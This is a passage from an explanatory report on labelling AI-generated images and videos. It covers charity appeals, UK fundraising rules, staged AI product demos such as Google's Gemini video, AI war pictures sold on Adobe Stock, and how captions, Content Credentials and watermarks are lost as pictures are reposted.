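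Experiments on other material had similar results. In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues found that AI-written and human-written fundraising letters both increased donations, but that the increase vanished when the use of AI was disclosed. In *Can AI-Generated Ads With Future Predictions Drive Higher Donations Than Human-Created Ads?*, Song and Song (2026) found that AI-made appeals generally had lower credibility and led to lower donation intentions, but that they did better than human-made ones when both made concrete predictions about the future.

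A charity might conclude that it should not disclose its use of generated images. During Ramadan in 2023, the British food charity Charity Right ran advertisements with real photographs and with generated versions of the same scenes, keeping the text, targeting and budget the same. Abbas (2025), in *Charity Right*, says that the two kinds of image raised almost the same amount. But people saw the generated images considerably more often, so those images must have raised less per view. Abbas gives no sample sizes or totals.

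Charity Right told the public about the AI images only after the campaign, and some people called them dishonest. It now uses generated images for quick tests and for advertisements aimed at people new to the charity, and real photographs to build long-term trust. Newcomers know least about how the charity makes its pictures, so they need a label most.

If donors give less once they know a picture is artificial, the charity has reason to find a better picture or explain its choice, not to hide that the picture was generated. Some of the money raised with unlabelled images may come from people who would have refused if they had known. The experiments do not show how many of those people would feel misled later, or whether they would give again.

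### Drawings, animation and hidden faces

Charities that want to protect someone's identity have several alternatives to a photorealistic generated image.

| Picture | Does it protect the person? | What viewers see if the caption is lost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic generated image | Yes, nobody real is shown | An apparent record of a real person | False evidence |
| Drawing or animation | Yes, if it changes identifying details | Obviously a drawing | Takes time and skill |
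| Photograph from behind or in silhouette | Partly | A real but unidentified person | Clothes or surroundings may identify them |
| Photograph with a blurred face | Partly | A real person whose identity somebody has hidden | May weaken sympathy |
| Photograph of a damaged place or object | Usually | A real place or object | Less personal |

Staying Put, a Bradford charity that supports survivors of domestic abuse, chose animation for a woman who wanted to tell her story anonymously. She helped the animation company, the Saltways, choose a style and plan the scenes. Bracegirdle, who co-founded the company, uses this case to argue that anonymity is no reason to use AI. The company sells animated films, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and a small charity may not be able to afford them. But the example shows that a survivor can stay anonymous and still control how others portray her.

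Viewers also seem to prefer images that do not imitate photographs. Bond reports that stylised pictures tended to be better received in the East Anglian study, while photorealistic ones attracted the most scrutiny and the strongest backlash. WWF used AI-generated paintings to show environmental collapse in "The Future of Nature", and Benest praises the campaign for clearly disclosing its use of AI. However, changing the style does not answer every objection. WWF Denmark faced complaints about using energy-intensive AI to promote sustainability, and critics could make the same complaint about AI-generated paintings.

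A blurred photograph is still real, but blurring may make people less generous. In *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions* (2023), participants shared money with somebody they saw on a video call, and gave less when software blurred that person's appearance. When the money went to a charity, the effect of blurring changed direction between studies. These results are therefore weak evidence about fundraising appeals, where donors see a picture of a stranger and usually never speak to them.

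For the flood appeal, the simplest choice would be a photograph of the flooded street without the woman. If the blogger copied it, the caption might give the wrong day, but the flood would be real. If the charity thinks donors need to see a person, it could use a drawing, which would also protect villagers' identities.

### What charity codes required in 2025 and 2026

The Fundraising Regulator oversees most charitable fundraising in Britain. Its *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025), in effect since 1 November 2025, forbids charities to mislead donors, whether by leaving out information, being unclear or exaggerating details. Charities must also have evidence for any claim, stated or implied, that people are likely to take literally. The code is not legally binding, but the regulator can publish its findings against charities and ask those registered with it to stop using its badge.

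These rules apply to the flood picture even though they do not mention generated images. Without a label, the picture implies that the woman is a real flood victim, and the charity has no evidence for that because it invented her. A label solves this problem, but the charity would still break the rule on exaggeration if the real water was only ankle-deep.

The Fundraising Regulator's *Guidance for using artificial intelligence in fundraising*, added in December 2025, recommends that charities publish a policy on how they use AI, especially if donors could mistake generated content for real people or situations. The greater the risk of misleading donors, the more open a charity should be. The published policy is enough in some cases, but in others donors need precise information about a particular use.

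A policy page would not be enough for the flood picture, because few donors would read it before giving and it is even further from the picture than Time's credit was from its cover. The charity needs a disclosure with the image, but the guidance does not specify where to put one. It suggests Content Credentials where feasible and proportionate to the risk, mainly so that charities can prove ownership if criminals misuse their material.

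Charity networks and individual organisations have given more specific advice. Bond's article recommends a published image policy, staff training and a move away from photorealism. *The ethics of using AI imagery* (2025), from the Dutch organisation Mensen met een Missie, accepts that AI images may have a place but warns that they can repeat stereotypes even when they show no real person. Health Action International added a section on AI to its image policy after the Lancet Global Health commentary. The policy's central principle, which applies equally to photographs, is that pictures of people should be equitable and accurate and should counter stereotypes.

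Bracegirdle gives the most practical advice on labels. A charity should write "This image was created using AI" in plain language, not in small print or metadata, and should preferably explain why. Publishing the prompt as well would be best practice. A prompt that asked for "waist-deep water" in the flood picture would show a donor who knew the village that the charity had exaggerated, even though its label was accurate.

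## What do AI companies and stock-image sellers owe?

A charity that generates a picture usually relies on another company's software, while an AI company may control the software itself and so can decide whether its pictures carry a machine-readable mark. Adobe, which makes Photoshop and the Firefly image generator, tells users in its guidelines (2026) that it may attach Content Credentials to anything they make or change with its generative tools, and forbids them to remove the credentials. The guidelines bind users but do not commit Adobe to put a visible label on the pictures it publishes itself.

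An AI company's pictures can also advertise what its product can do. Someone who mistakes the charity's flood picture for a photograph gets a false idea of a flood victim, but someone who misunderstands an AI company's picture may also buy the software with a false idea of what it can do.

### Illustrations, samples, demonstrations and advertisements

| Kind of picture | Purpose | What a viewer needs to know |
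|---|---|---|
| Illustration on a company blog | To accompany an article | That it is AI-generated, if it looks like a photograph |
| Sample output | To show what a generator can make | That it is AI-generated, by which model, and with how much selection and editing |
| Product demonstration | To show a product at work | What people gave the product, what it did and how long it took |
| Advertisement | To persuade people to buy | Whether anything that matters to a buyer is invented |

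An illustration on a company's blog raises much the same questions as one in a newspaper. If a company puts an AI-generated image of a nurse above an article about AI in hospitals, readers may think a real hospital uses the company's product. A clear caption can prevent that.

Sample outputs are riskier because companies choose them for their realism. In late July 2026 Justine Moore, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted an AI-generated video of 1990s schoolchildren predicting how people would use computers. She was praising Flux 3, a generator from Black Forest Labs, in which her firm had invested. Anyone who read the post could learn that the children weren't real, but Novak (2026), in *A16Z Brags That Its AI Is Great for Poisoning the Internet*, addressed readers who might have seen the clip and believed it.

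There is little commercial reason to leave an on-image label off a realistic AI-generated sample, because the sample impresses only people who know that it is artificial. A charity, by contrast, may fear that labeling an illustration will reduce donations.

In early 2025 Microsoft released a one-minute advertisement for its Surface computers that mixed filmed and AI-generated shots, but it disclosed the use of AI only later. Microsoft's *We made an ad with generative AI* explains that the team filmed close-ups of hands typing, because generators handled intricate movement badly, and generated brief shots of people in various workplaces. PetaPixel's *Microsoft Released an AI-Generated Ad and People Didn’t Realize* (2025) reports that the advertisement had been out for three months before this disclosure, though Microsoft put it at one month.

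The missing label probably did little harm to buyers, who want to know how the computer works, not whether the woman using it exists. But by publishing the explanation, Microsoft also made the advertisement a sample of what generators can do. The team probably went through thousands of prompts and corrected errors with conventional editing tools, so a customer should not expect the same result from one prompt.

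Samsung's teaser for the Galaxy S26 phone was worse, although it had a label. The clip, published in February 2026, promoted the phone's low-light video by showing two people skateboarding at night. Android Authority's *Samsung's latest Galaxy S26 teaser is pure AI slop* (2026) reported that Samsung disclosed its use of AI, and Weatherbed, a writer at The Verge, found the disclosure in fine print towards the end. BGR's *Samsung Is Using AI Slop To Promote Its New Android Phone* objected that Samsung could have shown footage from the new camera. A larger notice on the first frame would have reached more viewers, but they would still have had no reliable evidence of what the camera could record.

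Any picture, AI-generated or not, can misrepresent a product. In September 2025 Microsoft deleted a promotional picture of a Surface Pro whose screen appeared to show an iPad's interface. Windows Latest (2025) counted 483,000 views in 18 hours. It suspected that an image generator was responsible but had no proof.

A Google Super Bowl advertisement in February 2025 presented existing text as new AI output. It appeared to show Gemini, Google's AI model, writing a description of gouda for a Wisconsin cheese shop. Google removed a false statistic about gouda consumption from the description. Thurrott recounts that The Verge then found the description had been on the shop's website since August 2020, years before Gemini existed. Harrison Dupré, in *Google’s Super Bowl Ad Accidentally Shows Its AI Simply Plagiarizing*, concluded that Google had either faked the output or prompted Gemini to copy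 the text. Either way, viewers learned little about how well Gemini writes, and an "AI-generated" label would not have helped them.

### Google's Gemini video

Google introduced Gemini on 6 December 2023 with a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". In it, a person draws, gestures and moves objects while a voice, apparently Gemini's, responds almost at once. The video had a million views within about a day, according to TechCrunch.

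Google staged the conversation in the video, but the footage came from a camera, so a label for AI-generated pictures would not have applied. Google told Bloomberg that it had prompted Gemini with still frames from the footage and typed text. Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* adds that the spoken exchange was dubbed in later. Chen (2023) set out many of the real prompts in *How it's Made*, a post published on Google's developer blog the same day as the video.

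| Scene | What viewers saw | What Chen described |
|---|---|---|
| Hand gestures | Gemini watches silent gestures and recognises rock, paper, scissors | Three still pictures shown together, with a typed hint that it is a game |
| Planets | A person asks whether three drawings are in the correct order | The typed question also tells Gemini to consider distance from the sun |
| Cups and ball | Gemini follows a hidden ball as the cups move | Written instructions and two worked examples come first |

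When Gemini received only the picture of a fist, it described a person knocking on a wooden door. Chen also acknowledged that Gemini sometimes lost track of the ball when somebody swapped two empty cups. The video therefore suggested that Gemini could work out what a person was doing without the help that, according to the post, it often needed. Google may have had better results than the ones in the post. Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, later published a sequence in which Gemini answered the planets question without the hint about the sun, although an earlier instruction had described it as an expert on planets.

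Google disclosed some of this. The American law firm Kelley Drye notes that the video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout". In the video's description, which viewers had to expand, Google added that it had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers. The description also linked to Chen's post, the only one of the three disclosures that revealed the typed prompts.

The partial disclosures may have made the misunderstanding worse, because viewers who learn that a company has shortened a conversation can reasonably assume that it changed nothing else. Pixel Envy's *Google's Tricky Gemini Demo* reports that its writer had taken the video for a real experience that Google had only sped up.

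People who saw only a copy of the video could learn even less. If the whole video was copied without its description, only the words about shortened sequences remained. A clip of the rock, paper, scissors scene, nearly three minutes in, had no disclosure unless the person who posted it added one. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, shared the video on X to show Gemini's capabilities "in action", but the note about delays was in the YouTube description.

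Google's staff then defended the video in two incompatible ways, as a record and as an illustration. Robison (2023) reported in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice-president, called it "completely real" and said that all the prompts and responses were real. Vinyals said it illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like". Hsiao's defence is hard to accept because Google had not used the spoken questions in the video as its prompts. Vinyals's is more plausible, but the title "Hands-on with Gemini" gave viewers little reason to expect an illustration.

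TechCrunch suggested that nobody would have objected if the video had opened with a statement that it was a stylised representation of interactions researchers had tested. That would have helped people who watched from the beginning, but to protect viewers of short clips, Google would have had to keep a notice on screen throughout, such as "Simulated conversation: Gemini received still pictures and typed prompts."

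The National Advertising Division, an American advertising self-regulator, later asked whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video, and how quickly. In September 2024, Google agreed to remove the standalone video from search results and show it only with the post explaining how it was made (BBB National Programs, *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini*, 2024). The regulator closed the case without ruling on whether the video was misleading. Google's change put the explanation back beside its own copy nine months after publication, but did not add it to clips that other people had already saved.

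### War pictures on Adobe Stock

Google made and published the Gemini video, but different people made, sold and published the war pictures on Adobe Stock. Adobe Stock is a marketplace where contributors upload pictures and customers pay to use them. It began accepting AI-generated pictures in 2022 and required contributors to declare them.

A few weeks into the Israel-Hamas war in 2023, the Australian news outlet Crikey reported that Adobe was selling realistic AI-generated pictures of the conflict. Search results mixed them with photographs. One, titled "Conflict between Israel and Palestine generative AI", appeared to show a missile attack on a city. Several small news sites, blogs and newsletters published it without saying that AI had made it, and Crikey could not tell whether they knew.

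Vice's *Adobe Is Selling AI-Generated Images of Violence in Gaza and Israel* found that Adobe's site labeled these pictures as AI-generated, but that some of their titles did not. Some titles, such as "Large explosion illuminating the skyline in Palestine" (listed in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Generative AI Adobe stock images depicting the Israel and Palestine conflict*), could have passed for news captions. Adobe accurately replied that the pictures were labeled both when contributors submitted them and when they went on sale, but readers of a news site do not see Adobe's listings.

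The licence did not require customers to pass the label on. Under the terms Adobe (2023) updated in September, customers who used a picture editorially had to credit it, normally with the contributor's name followed by "stock.adobe.com", but the required wording did not mention AI. The general restrictions covered defamatory and illegal uses, among others, but did not specifically forbid misleading ones. A news site could therefore print the correct credit and readers could still mistake the contributor for a photographer.

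### What Adobe changed

On 22 November 2023, Adobe banned contributors from giving generated pictures titles that implied they showed an actual newsworthy event (Hay, *Clarification on generative AI submission guidelines*, 2023). This rule can remove a false caption from a listing without removing the picture. Five days later, PetaPixel found that a search for "Israel-Palestine conflict" still returned almost entirely generated images (*Adobe Stock Changes Policy on AI Images Depicting Real Events*, 2023). The photography website Light Stalking reported that Adobe admitted it could not ultimately control how people used the pictures.

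By mid-December, listings carried the notice "Generated with AI. Editorial use must not be misleading or deceptive." The licence already required customers to follow any extra restrictions in a picture's details panel, so the notice probably gave Adobe contractual grounds to act against a misleading publisher. But it did not specify what publishers should write, and some of them found it confusing. In *What does this mean* (2023), a discussion on Adobe's user forum, one customer had stopped using AI-generated pictures because the notice seemed to restrict them to editorial use. Volunteers explained that commercial use was allowed and that publishers should make the AI origin clear to readers.

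Adobe's public position also became firmer. In November 2023 it said customers "should" clearly mark stock content in editorial use. By September 2024 it said they "must", and threatened to end the rights of publishers who used pictures deceptively (Adobe, 2024). It had also tripled its moderation team and reclassified or removed more than 100,000 items. In January 2025 a contributor reported in *ATTENTION! Starting today, Adobe Stock hides AI images for customers BY DEFAULT!* (2025) that searches now excluded generated images unless customers changed the setting. If that applied to all customers, editors were much less likely to choose a generated image by accident.

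Adobe's licence does not yet reflect these statements. The January version (Adobe, 2026) expressly forbids misleading use only for pictures marked "editorial use only", a category that does not automatically include generated pictures. For generated pictures, a publisher still has to read the general rule about extra restrictions together with any notice on the listing. The standard credit still does not mention AI.

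Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines* (2026), updated in June, require contributors to tick a box for all content made with generative software, and forbid descriptions of real news events in titles, prompts and keywords. Contributors must file realistic generated pictures under "Photos", so the box, rather than the category, identifies them as generated. They must also declare a photograph if they used AI to add a new person or object, but not if they used it to extend the background or remove distracting people. That exemption is generous, since the European Commission recognised in its July 2026 guidelines that removing an object can change a picture's meaning.

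These rules depend on honest declarations and on moderators catching false ones. In *Adobe stock is no longer fit for professional use* (2025), a documentary maker who could not use generated material described downloading ten video previews and finding that at least three seemed to be unlabelled AI. One customer's judgement of ten clips cannot show how common the problem is, but it shows why a missing label is weak evidence that a camera made the picture. Adobe (2026) added AI editing to its stock site in April 2026, so customers can now recolour a sweater or remove a building before they download a picture. The contributor's declaration cannot cover those changes.

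### Does control of the tool create a stricter duty?

The argument for a stricter duty is that a company that runs a generator knows a picture is artificial as soon as it makes it and can mark the file at almost no cost, while an editor who finds a copy later may be unable to tell. This argument is strongest for a company's own sample outputs, because the company controls the generator, the file and the post, and benefits when people admire the result.

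It applies less directly to Adobe Stock, where contributors may have used another company's generator. Adobe's duty there comes mainly from what contributors declare and from the money it earns by selling their pictures. Control of a marking tool also does not explain what Google owed viewers of the Gemini video, because a watermark would not have revealed the typed prompts. Google had to explain the prompts because only Google knew how it had run the tests. Viewers could not check for themselves with the most capable version of Gemini because it was not due for release until the following year.

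Stock-image sellers can reply that it is buyers or editors who use the pictures misleadingly, which is a good answer to much of the criticism in 2023. The picture that spread had "generative AI" in its title, so anyone who licensed it from Adobe could have known what it was. An editor who put it beside a war report as if it showed the war made a claim that Adobe had not. Adobe also has good reason not to print a label on every generated picture, since many customers want them for packaging or decoration.

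But the reply does not apply to publishers who never saw the listing. Some of the websites may have copied the picture from one another, as the blogger copied the flood picture. UTS, an Australian university, describes a German regional news site, Nordhessen-Journal, that published AI-generated war pictures, apparently believing they were authentic stock photographs.

Adobe could do more for these publishers without taking over the editor's job. The licence already lets it specify a different credit for a particular picture, so it could require "AI-generated" in the credit for every generated one. Adobe already stores the required credit in the file's metadata for pictures marked "editorial use only", and could do the same for generated pictures. An editor who copied the credit would then also copy the disclosure. Adobe would also need to clear up its instructions. Its *How customers can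 use your content* (2026) tells contributors that customers do not have to name them, but the licence requires a credit for editorial use.

If the flood charity had bought its picture from Adobe Stock, the title might have been "Woman carrying a pot through floodwater". That title names no event, so it would probably comply with Adobe's rules. The charity would still owe its donors the same caption as if it had generated the picture itself.

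## How do labels get lost as an image circulates?

When someone saves the charity's picture, the caption isn't saved with it, so the label is lost without anyone deleting it. Other disclosures disappear in equally ordinary ways, some of them automatic, so several people can share a picture without knowing that it once had a label.

### What ordinary copying does to each disclosure

The safest way to pass on the charity's post is the platform's own share button, which keeps the caption and any platform label attached.

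When someone saves a picture and uploads it again, the new post contains only the text that person writes. The original caption and credit are lost, as is the platform's label, which was attached to the old post rather than the picture. In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI-generated files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloaded them again where they could. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the metadata of the downloaded files, although some files from YouTube also contained Content Credentials. Another site can therefore detect TikTok's label from the file, but it generally can't detect a label this way for pictures from Instagram or X.

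Cropping mainly affects labels on the image itself. People crop pictures to fit a square frame or enlarge a face, and they can easily cut off a small note in a corner, such as Amnesty's.

A screenshot loses the image's metadata but keeps the caption if the user leaves it in the frame. The caption then becomes part of the pixels and stays with later copies, like an on-image label.

Apps also recompress pictures, saving them again as smaller files to reduce storage or data use. The new file looks much the same, but the app may not copy the old metadata into it. Repeated compression can also blur small lettering.

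Many platforms remove metadata from uploaded pictures and videos. One reason is privacy, since a photograph's metadata can include where it was taken. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test with a clip from OpenAI's Sora. None of the eight platforms kept the clip's Content Credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, by putting the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description they had to open, and it did not mention AI.

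Metadata may be missing even from the publisher's own website. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for news pictures, examined 19 images from ZDF's news site around 1 July 2026. IPTC's *ZDF Heute* reports that only one image had any of the IPTC fields it looked for (a creation date), and none showed Content Credentials. The IPTC says some of the delivery networks that speed up websites can strip metadata. The check does not show whether ZDF's images had any metadata originally. But a charity that relies on Content Credentials would need to download the picture from its own page to find out whether visitors receive them.

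| Event | Caption or credit | On-image label | Platform label | Metadata | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the original post | Kept | Kept | Kept | Unchanged | Kept |
| Saving and reposting without the caption | Lost | Kept | Lost, unless the platform labels the new post | May survive in the saved file | Usually kept |
| Cropping | Kept only if copied separately | Lost if outside the crop | Lost, unless the platform labels the new post | Often lost or no longer valid | May survive |
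| Screenshot | Lost, unless in the frame | Kept if in the frame | Lost, unless in the frame | Lost | May survive |
| Recompression | Unchanged | Kept, but small text may blur | Unchanged | Often lost or no longer valid | Usually kept |
| Metadata removal on upload | Unchanged | Unchanged | May still appear if the platform reads the metadata first | Lost | Kept |
| Platform does not read or show marks | Unchanged | Unchanged | Appears only if the uploader declares AI use | Invisible to ordinary users | Invisible to ordinary users |

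Several of these events can happen in one step. For example, the supporter's cropped screenshot removed the caption, the platform label and the metadata.

### Pictures that lost their explanation

In March 2023, Americans expected prosecutors to charge Donald Trump. Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, used the image generator Midjourney to make pictures of police arresting Trump. He wrote on Twitter that he was making them while waiting for Trump's arrest. Other users copied the pictures without those words. Some people who saw the copies wondered whether they were news photographs, and fact-checkers explained that no arrest had taken place.

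Pablo Xavier, a construction worker from the Chicago area, used Midjourney to make a picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket. He told BuzzFeed News that he had posted it in a Facebook group for AI art and on a Reddit forum for Midjourney users. Members of those groups did not need a caption because they expected generated pictures. When the picture reached Twitter, it appeared without that context, and many people took it for a photograph.

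Higgins disclosed in the text of his post that his picture was generated, and Xavier relied on the nature of the forum to make that clear, so a saved copy of either image had no disclosure. Both pictures were jokes, but a charity's picture could lose its explanation in the same way. The generated war pictures on Adobe Stock had a more formal label, but customers published them without it.

These cases are famous because millions of people saw the copies and reporters then looked for the makers, so they cannot show how often a labelled picture loses its label. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), a collection of 600 AI images and 638 real photographs for testing detection software, comes closer to a systematic record because human reviewers checked the evidence for each image. One example is a picture of an arrival at a hospital. The collected post disclosed that AI had enhanced the picture, and a fact-checking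 organisation separately reported finding an invisible watermark. Someone who had only the picture could still have learned about the AI from the watermark. But the collection records evidence about individual images and does not track them from one copy to the next.

### How signed metadata works

Content Credentials record facts about a picture's history, which C2PA (2025) calls its "provenance". When the charity generates its flood picture, the software writes a list of statements called a manifest, which can include the tool's name, the date and the use of AI. It also calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's data that changes if the data changes. The software company then signs the manifest with a secret digital key.

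A program that checks the credentials recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It also checks that the signature is valid and that the signer is on a list of trusted companies. If all these checks pass, the program can show the charity's donors where the file came from, even if they saved the original a year ago and no longer have the caption.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critical analysis of the credentials standard, points out that the standard promises to detect tampering with the credentials and changes to only some parts of the file. A valid signature also does not make the credentials' statements true, so trust in them depends on trust in the signer. The credentials could confirm that a generator made the woman in the flood picture, but not that the water in the village was waist-deep.

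The most important limit for circulating pictures is that the C2PA standard offers no protection against the complete removal of a manifest, as C2PA acknowledges. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading among the things that strip credentials. Once they are gone, the file contains no sign that they ever existed. Missing credentials are not evidence that a camera made the picture, since many cameras and older files never had them.

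Most images that people check seem to have no record of their origin. In 31,734 checks made with the company Uravation's online AI image checker, 5.8% of the images had C2PA data and 87.3% had no record of generation, photography or editing, according to Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026). People choose which images to check, so these figures are not estimates for the whole internet. The checker gave a high score for looking AI-generated to only 39.9% of the images with a record of generative AI, so appearance alone would have been a poor substitute for those records.

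### The digital source type field

The IPTC's digital source type is a metadata field that records how a picture was made, using a fixed list of values. One value means a camera captured it, and another, "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", means generative AI created it. Because the values are standard codes rather than free text, a platform can turn them into a label in any language.

Software can store the field as ordinary photo metadata or inside a signed C2PA manifest. Ordinary metadata is simpler for websites to read, but anyone can edit it without breaking a signature. An app that discards all metadata removes both versions.

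AI companies store the metadata field that marks an image as AI-generated in different places. According to IPTC, in March 2026 Meta AI wrote it as ordinary metadata, while OpenAI and Google put it inside C2PA manifests and used different versions of the standard. Instagram appeared to read only the ordinary metadata, and LinkedIn only the manifests. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's version. An image could therefore keep its mark and still get no label because the platform could not read the mark where the generator had put it. IPTC recommends that generators write the field in both places, which would solve much of this problem without new technology.

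### Restoring a label from the picture itself

An invisible watermark is in the pixels, so it does not depend on metadata. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Google uses for all its AI-generated images. After the generator has finished, a program called an encoder adds the watermark by slightly changing the picture. Another program, the decoder, later looks for it. The watermark can also contain a short code, which may identify the model or point to a fuller record.

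Google designed the pattern to survive everyday changes such as compression and simple geometric alterations. A stronger pattern is easier to find after such changes but more likely to spoil the picture, and a longer code makes this trade-off harder. The decoder will also raise a small number of false alarms. When Gowal and colleagues compared systems, they set each one to flag one unmarked image in 1,000. At that rate, a platform that checked a million camera photographs would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them, and could label real pictures of a flood as AI-generated.

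Fingerprinting identifies a picture without adding anything to it. Software calculates a short code from the picture's general appearance and compares it with codes in a database. Small edits leave the code the same or nearly the same, so a recompressed copy of the flood picture could still match the charity's original. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that different pictures can also produce matching codes, and they recommend that a person review possible matches. The method works only if somebody has put the original in the database. Similarly, a reverse image search could lead one of the relatives from the screenshot back to the appeal page and its caption only if the page is still online and the search engine has indexed it.

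These methods are more useful together. Suppose the charity's software signs a manifest, stores a copy on a server and puts a reference number in the watermark. A platform that receives the picture without metadata can read the number from the pixels, fetch the stored manifest and show viewers a label, even though nobody in between kept one. Young and colleagues rate signed metadata alone as vulnerable to removal by platforms, but metadata combined with a watermark as resistant.

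Young and colleagues' main recommendation is that public tools show only results they can confirm with high confidence, which requires the picture's hash to match the one in the manifest. The relatives' cropped screenshot would fail this test because the picture has changed, even if the watermark was readable and led to the right manifest. A public tool following the recommendation would not restore the label to the family's copy.

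The caution is reasonable because a photographer might use an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph, and a detector that only checked for the watermark might then label the whole picture AI-generated. But withholding the result from ordinary users leaves them without a warning about slightly changed copies, which are the most likely to have lost their captions. Young and colleagues allow platforms to show less certain results if they clearly distinguish them from more certain ones. A notice such as "This may be an edited copy of an AI-generated picture" would warn the relatives without claiming too much.

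There is some evidence that watermarks survive being uploaded to platforms. Most of the original signals were gone from the files that Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded, but OpenAI's and Google's verification tools could still detect their own companies' watermarks. This small test covered one upload and download, not cropped screenshots or a series of reposts, which is why *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) advises organisations that use watermarks to test them against cropping, re-encoding and transfers through messaging apps.

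People also need access to the right detector. One tool can cover several generators: OpenAI now uses Google's SynthID watermark alongside Content Credentials, and Rijsbosch and colleagues also found SynthID in pictures from the video company Runway. But in August 2026 Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, found detectors for only six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of those detectors. Someone who receives the flood picture in a chat does not know which company's software made it, and may not suspect there is anything to check.

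### Do platforms turn the marks into labels?

Most audits have tested a favourable case, uploading a new file directly from the generator. A platform that fails to label that file is even less likely to label a screenshot of a repost.

| Audit | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 169 labelled, or 33% |
| The Washington Post, 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | One platform labelled it, in the description |
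| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on the same five platforms as in October | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files from ten AI tools, uploaded to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube | 36 of 59 uploads labelled, or 61% |

In its first audit, Indicator spent three weeks publishing AI-generated images and videos. Pinterest did best but labelled only 55% of them. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only material made with its own tool. The companies that responded did not dispute the findings and said their labelling would improve.

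Indicator's second audit used generators from Google, Meta and OpenAI. YouTube labelled about half of the files and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. The result depended on the generator, the platform and the device used for the upload. According to the IPTC, LinkedIn scored 67% because it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but missed Meta's files, so its score reflected which metadata format it could read.

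By September Instagram had gone from worst to best. Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on 14 of 17 uploads there, compared with ten of 17 on TikTok, seven of 17 on X and five of eight on YouTube. They used different generators and far fewer files than Indicator, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but a change this large is unlikely to be only chance. Results for still images were more uneven, with Instagram labelling eight of nine and TikTok and X four each. TikTok did not label OpenAI's image, even though the image carried Content Credentials, and only Instagram labelled Adobe's.

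At least 15 of the 17 files contained a detectable machine-readable mark, so missing marks explain only a few of the failures. The platforms either did not read the marks or did not act on them.

The same researchers also searched for posts by ordinary users, using terms connected to public risks, including "flood" and "war". They judged 43 of a sample of 400 posts to be deep fakes, roughly as the EU defines the term, and only 14 of the 43 had a platform label. This lower rate is more relevant to the flood picture's later circulation, because some of these files had probably passed through apps that removed their metadata. The sample is small, and the researchers could have missed the most convincing fakes.

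Even when a platform adds a label, viewers may not see it. In a larger set of posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that TikTok and X displayed all their AI labels directly, but that 40% of Instagram's and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the description. Instagram's labels were now visible on its website, which they had not been before. *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (Kuipers, 2025), a master's thesis on more than 12,000 YouTube and TikTok videos, found that most of YouTube's labels were in places that viewers could easily overlook, and that many were on videos that did not need one under YouTube's own rules.

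Platforms also rely on uploaders to declare AI use. Indicator concludes that platforms seem to accept low detection rates for other companies' AI content and are shifting responsibility to users. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that Instagram shifted more of this responsibility to users in early December 2026. Puri (2026) reports in *Meta Blocks Unlabelled Photorealistic AI Images From Instagram Recommendations* that Meta will restrict recommendations of undisclosed realistic AI images, videos and audio on Instagram and Facebook, and that creators can appeal if Meta detects AI by mistake.

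This policy gives the charity a strong reason to declare its picture, since an undeclared one would reach fewer people. It does less about later copies, because the blogger believes the flood picture is a photograph and so sees nothing to declare. If the screenshot has no readable mark, Meta may not recognise it as AI-generated either.

### What survives three reposts?

None of these audits followed a picture through several reposts, so any estimate of label loss along a chain requires assumptions. Suppose that in each repost the caption has a 50% chance of surviving, the metadata 30% and an on-image label 90%. The chance that a disclosure survives three reposts is then its single-repost chance cubed.

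| Disclosure | Survives one repost | Calculation | Survives three reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 50% | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Metadata | 30% | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 2.7% |
| On-image label | 90% | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 72.9% |

If the three disclosures survived independently, the chance of losing all of them would be the product of their separate chances of loss. The chance that at least one survived would then be:

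1 − (0.875 × 0.973 × 0.271) ≈ 0.77

About 77% of copies would have some disclosure. The on-image label would remain on 72.9%, and another 4% would have lost it to cropping but kept the caption or metadata.

But the disclosures do not survive independently, because one screenshot removes both the caption and the metadata. The next table divides reposts into four kinds, in proportions that keep each disclosure's survival rate the same as before.

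| Kind of repost | Share of reposts | Caption | Metadata | On-image label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards the original file with its caption | 30% | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Uploads the picture again and copies the caption | 20% | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Takes a screenshot of the whole picture only | 40% | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Takes a tightly cropped screenshot | 10% | Lost | Lost | Lost |

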